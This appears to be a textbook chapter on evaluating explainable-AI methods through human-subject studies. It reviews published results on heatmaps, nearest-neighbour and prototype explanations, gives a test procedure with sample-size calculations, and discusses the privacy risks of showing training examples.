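Retraining a network can show whether rulers affect its predictions, but it takes an experiment with people to find out whether a dermatologist makes better decisions after seeing the rulers highlighted, or after seeing three similar moles. The result depends on what the experimenter asks the participants to do.

### What a study can measure

| Measure | The participant's task | What a good result can hide |
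|---|---|---|
| Preference | Choose the better of two explanations | Neither explanation may match what the model does |
| Predicting the model | Say what the model will output | The person may not notice when the output is wrong |
| Catching errors | Accept or reject the model's answer | The person may not know the right answer |
| Team decisions | Make the final decision with the model's help | Copying an accurate model also scores well |

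People tend to prefer explanations that agree with their own view of the input. If a model relies on the ruler in a photo of a mole, a dermatologist could therefore prefer a heatmap that wrongly highlights the mole, even though only a heatmap that highlights the ruler would give her reason to doubt the prediction.

### Early evidence that people like examples

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), asked 455 people recruited online to compare explanations of four classifiers, one each for small photographs, tweets, spoken words and heart traces (ECGs). For each comparison, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and explanations from two methods, and chose the better explanation. The example-based method showed the training cases closest to the input in a late layer of the network. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method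 won, so 50% means no preference.

| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heart traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | not tested | not tested |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a heatmap) | 50.8 | not tested | 48.1 | 42.0 |

Examples lost only on text, where single words are easy to read and the nearest tweets could seem unrelated to the input. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the sky around an aeroplane, silence in a recording or the flat part of a heart trace, which Jeyakumar and colleagues think made them less popular. But the classifier may have used the sky, in which case the heatmap was faithful and participants rated it lower for showing what the classifier used.

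*When more precision is worse* (2026) describes a similar preference. In an earlier study, people rated an image classifier higher when the pictures used to explain its decision closely matched the scene. They did not seem to realise that a classifier relying on the details of one scene might fail in others.

### Heatmaps against nearest neighbours

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three closest training images with the predicted label. One type of heatmap came from a separate network that outlines the most conspicuous object and uses no information from the classifier.

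The classifier was right about a third of the photographs and wrong about another third. The remaining third were adversarial images, with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
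| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On everyday photographs, people shown neighbours did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or the conspicuous-object heatmap, but the article does not report a significant advantage over showing no explanation. Even the group without explanations saw a definition of the label and three random training images of that class before each question, so the comparison measures what the nearest images add to typical ones. People shown GradCAM did about as well as those shown the conspicuous-object heatmap, which ignored the classifier, so they seem to have gained little from information about the model.

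Seeing neighbours made people significantly less accurate on dog breeds. But when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the dataset, people shown neighbours did best, with 82.9% correct. Accepting or rejecting labels by a confidence threshold, with no person involved, was correct 81.1% of the time.

The share of wrong predictions probably explains much of this reversal. Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made users more willing to accept the label, which helps when labels are usually right and hurts when they are usually wrong. In an invented example, dermatologists accept 85% of a model's correct predictions and 45% of its wrong ones, and these figures rise to 92% and 60% when the dermatologists also see neighbours.

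| | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements if the model is right half the time | 70% | 66% |
| Correct judgements if the model is right 80% of the time | 79% | 81.6% |
| Wrong predictions accepted per 1,000 cases, at 80% | 90 | 120 |

At 80%, the neighbours raise the overall score because the dermatologists reject 56 fewer correct predictions, though they also accept 30 more wrong ones. Whether this is an improvement for patients depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

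Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps that overlapped more with the labelled object led to better judgements. The correlation was never above 0.22. In a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers, those shown neighbours did better than those shown GradCAM (76.7% against 68.0%), but each group had only five or six people.

### Prototype networks

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They compared heatmaps from GradCAM and BagNet with two networks that classify by prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

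In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was right, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The photographs showed birds, and Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations.

| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Chose the right class out of four when the model was right |
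|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as support for what one already believes. However, participants might have accepted about as many wrong predictions without explanations. The study had no group without explanations to compare, because a photograph with neither a species name nor an explanation would have given people nothing to judge.

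The ranking of explanation methods changes with the task. With ProtoPNet, people accepted correct predictions 19.6 points more often than wrong ones, the largest gap of any method, while the gap with GradCAM was only 5.2 points. But GradCAM was clearly best when people could compare four explanations. This advantage disappeared when the model was wrong, and GradCAM users then chose the right class only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

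Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph that the network had matched it with. For ProtoTree, their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the network's similarity scores, so people may not see a resemblance between parts the network scores as similar. Participants still valued the explanations. For low-risk uses, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate. For high-risk uses, they wanted a gain of 10.9 points.

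*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. It also objects that HIVE hid the similarity values and sorted the prototypes by class, which the networks do not do. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. The results therefore apply to simplified explanations, and the full versions could be more informative or harder to read.

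### Better performance without better ratings

More recent studies compare versions of the same kind of explanation. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested two ways of choosing neighbours. They showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were assumed not to know. Each digit came with the network's prediction and three training images from the predicted class. One group saw the images closest to the digit, and the other saw images more typical of the class.

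Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. People who saw typical images judged 70% of the predictions correctly and took 12.9 seconds per digit, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for people who saw the nearest images. The first group was also more doubtful of wrong predictions but just as confident in correct ones. A likely reason is that the nearest images can share the unusual features that misled the network, whereas typical images make the mismatch visible.

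Ratings of helpfulness and trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey alone would not have detected the improvement. Every group saw neighbours, so the study is evidence for one selection method over another, but not for showing neighbours rather than none.

*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between performance and opinion. In the study, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries from one to four similar cases. Some participants saw the cases as they were, and others saw them adjusted towards the case they were estimating. For example, if a similar house sold for $500,000, and the new house has extra space worth $10,000 but a location worth $15,000 less, the adjusted price is $495,000.

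The most successful version changed one attribute at a time and used the model's predictions to work out each adjustment. It led to significantly smaller errors than unadjusted cases or two simpler kinds of adjustment, but people did not rate its cases as significantly more helpful. Errors fell when the number of cases rose from one to two but increased between three and four, which is a good reason to keep such lists short. Five property professionals who tried the tool liked the small steps, but one warned that the intermediate houses had no real market price.

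### How accurate a highlighted region needs to be

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more faithful regions help people predict a model's output. They created curves whose class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random ups and downs elsewhere made this stretch hard to find. A simulated AI always classified the curves correctly, and a heatmap highlighted either exactly the decisive stretch or an area shifted partly off it.

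Two hundred participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Predicted the AI correctly | Said they understood how it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but not meaningfully different between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. A small gain on an automatic faithfulness test, such as deletion, may therefore make no difference to readers.

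A perfect heatmap showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out what mattered there, and not everyone did. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule.

### Running a test

The following procedure suits the dermatologist's case, where the explanation should help her decide when to trust the network.

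1. Before collecting any data, write down the task, one main measure and the smallest improvement worth having. GradCAM's results in HIVE show how easily a different task can produce a different winner.
2. Assign participants to groups at random. The control group sees the photograph, the prediction and the confidence, and another group also sees the explanation. If possible, add a group with an uninformative explanation of the same form, such as a heatmap made without the classifier or random cases from the predicted class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study with all three groups, in which uninformative heatmaps made people worse at predicting the model than no explanation did.
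3. Choose cases the participants have not seen, and make about half of the predictions wrong. Include errors the model made with high confidence, since the confidence figure already warns people about the others.
4. Let everyone practise with feedback, and withhold the answers during the test.
5. Report how often each group accepted correct and wrong predictions. Then weight the two figures by the model's real error rate, and compare the result with the model working alone.
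6. Ask for ratings of trust and helpfulness at the end, and report them separately.

The comparison with the model alone matters because people working with an AI often do better than people on their own but no better than the AI, as *AI Knows Best?* (2025) notes. An explanation can improve a person's decisions even when the hospital would have done better to follow the model.

### How many judgements are enough

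Suppose the control group judges 70% of predictions correctly and the smallest improvement worth having is a rise to 75%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of judgements needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a rise to 80%, the same formula gives about 290, so smaller effects need much larger studies. If the main measure is the share of errors caught, only judgements of wrong predictions count towards the total.

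The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. If each person makes 20 judgements, each group needs 63 people to reach 1,250. But one person's judgements are often related, because someone who has understood the explanation gets most of them right. Each additional judgement from that person adds less information than an independent one would.

The spread of individual scores differed between published studies. In Nguyen and colleagues' confidence-only group, the standard deviation was 8.3 percentage points, almost exactly what 30 independent answers per person would produce. In Baer and colleagues' group with perfect heatmaps, it was 23.7 points, while 20 independent answers would give 10.3, so the variance was 5.25 times as large as independent answers would produce. Multiplying 1,250 judgements by 5.25 gives about 6,560 per group, or 328 people making 20 each.

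Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points. With 50 people per group, that would have let them detect a difference of 8.6 points with 80% power in a one-sided test. The actual spread was larger, which helps to explain why their comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. A pilot study with 20 or 30 people gives a rough estimate of the spread. The analysis should compare average scores per person instead of treating all answers as independent. The study should also use many different cases, since a few unusually easy photographs could determine the result.

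Recruiting people online is affordable. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3 for about 20 minutes. At that rate, two groups of 63 would cost £378 and two groups of 328 would cost £1,968, before the recruitment site's fees. Dermatologists would cost far more. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries language models as substitutes for human participants, including in a task that presents two nearest neighbours. Such a simulation might help to find confusing instructions, but researchers would need to compare its results with human results before using it in place of participants.

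### Neighbours that make a wrong answer convincing

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines *overreliance* as accepting an AI's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to it. Neighbours can encourage this because they look like independent evidence. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with adversarial dog photographs, people who saw an explanation tended to agree with the wrong label more often than those who saw only the AI's confidence. The neighbours often showed a breed so similar to the real one that lay users could not tell them apart.

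Taking neighbours only from the predicted class, as both Nguyen and colleagues and Ford and Keane did, can make the problem worse. If a skin network wrongly predicts "malignant", such a search returns three malignant moles even when nine of the ten nearest cases in the archive are benign. The dermatologist then sees none of the cases that contradict the prediction.

A simple safeguard is to check the prediction against the labels of the nearest cases from all classes, as described earlier. The tool can also show the closest case from the most likely alternative class. Each neighbour should come with its confirmed diagnosis and the network's prediction for it, because a network that misclassified the neighbours deserves less trust on the new case. Ford and Keane's results support adding a few typical cases of the predicted class. The other suggestions follow from how the search works, and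 they need testing with people too.

Another approach is to make people consider the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their own diagnosis before they see the network's. Adding more explanation may not be enough. In a small study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and this did not change after they read an explanation. The study did not test regions or neighbours.

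### Showing other people's records

A training example shown as an explanation may be someone else's medical record, whereas a heatmap is drawn on the patient's own photograph. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 articles on the conflict between privacy and explanations. Researchers have used explanations to find out whether a person's record was in the training data, infer sensitive attributes, and reconstruct a complete training set.

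Example-based explanations make some of these attacks easy. Someone who has a photograph of a person's mole can submit it to the tool. If the same photograph comes back as the nearest neighbour, the person is in the archive, and the label beside it reveals the diagnosis. An attacker can also copy the archive by submitting many different photographs. With three neighbours per answer, copying 10,000 records would take at least 3,334 queries.

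Removing names and cropping the photographs reduces the risk, but a tattoo or an unusual combination of age and diagnosis can still identify someone. Limiting the number of queries slows copying but doesn't protect the records the tool shows. If the tool shows similar cases, the best protection is to draw them from a separate archive of photographs that patients have agreed to let others see.

Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest anonymising training examples with *differential privacy*, which adds randomness so that the published result hardly depends on any one record. They left its effect on the explanations for future work. Showing unaltered training records is hard to reconcile with this guarantee, because each record depends entirely on the person it came from. A tool could instead show artificial examples generated under the guarantee, but these could not be evidence that a particular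 real record influenced the prediction.

Switching to heatmaps or feature scores avoids displaying records, but it doesn't remove the risk entirely. Allana and colleagues report attacks on many types of explanation, including some used in commercial systems.

Influence scores leave less choice about which records to show, since they identify particular training points. In the earlier hospital example, the model misjudged children because its training data included only four. Developers with permission to read those records need to see all four to diagnose the fault. A patient's family can be told that the model had very little data on children, which explains the error without revealing who the four children were or which of them returned to hospital.
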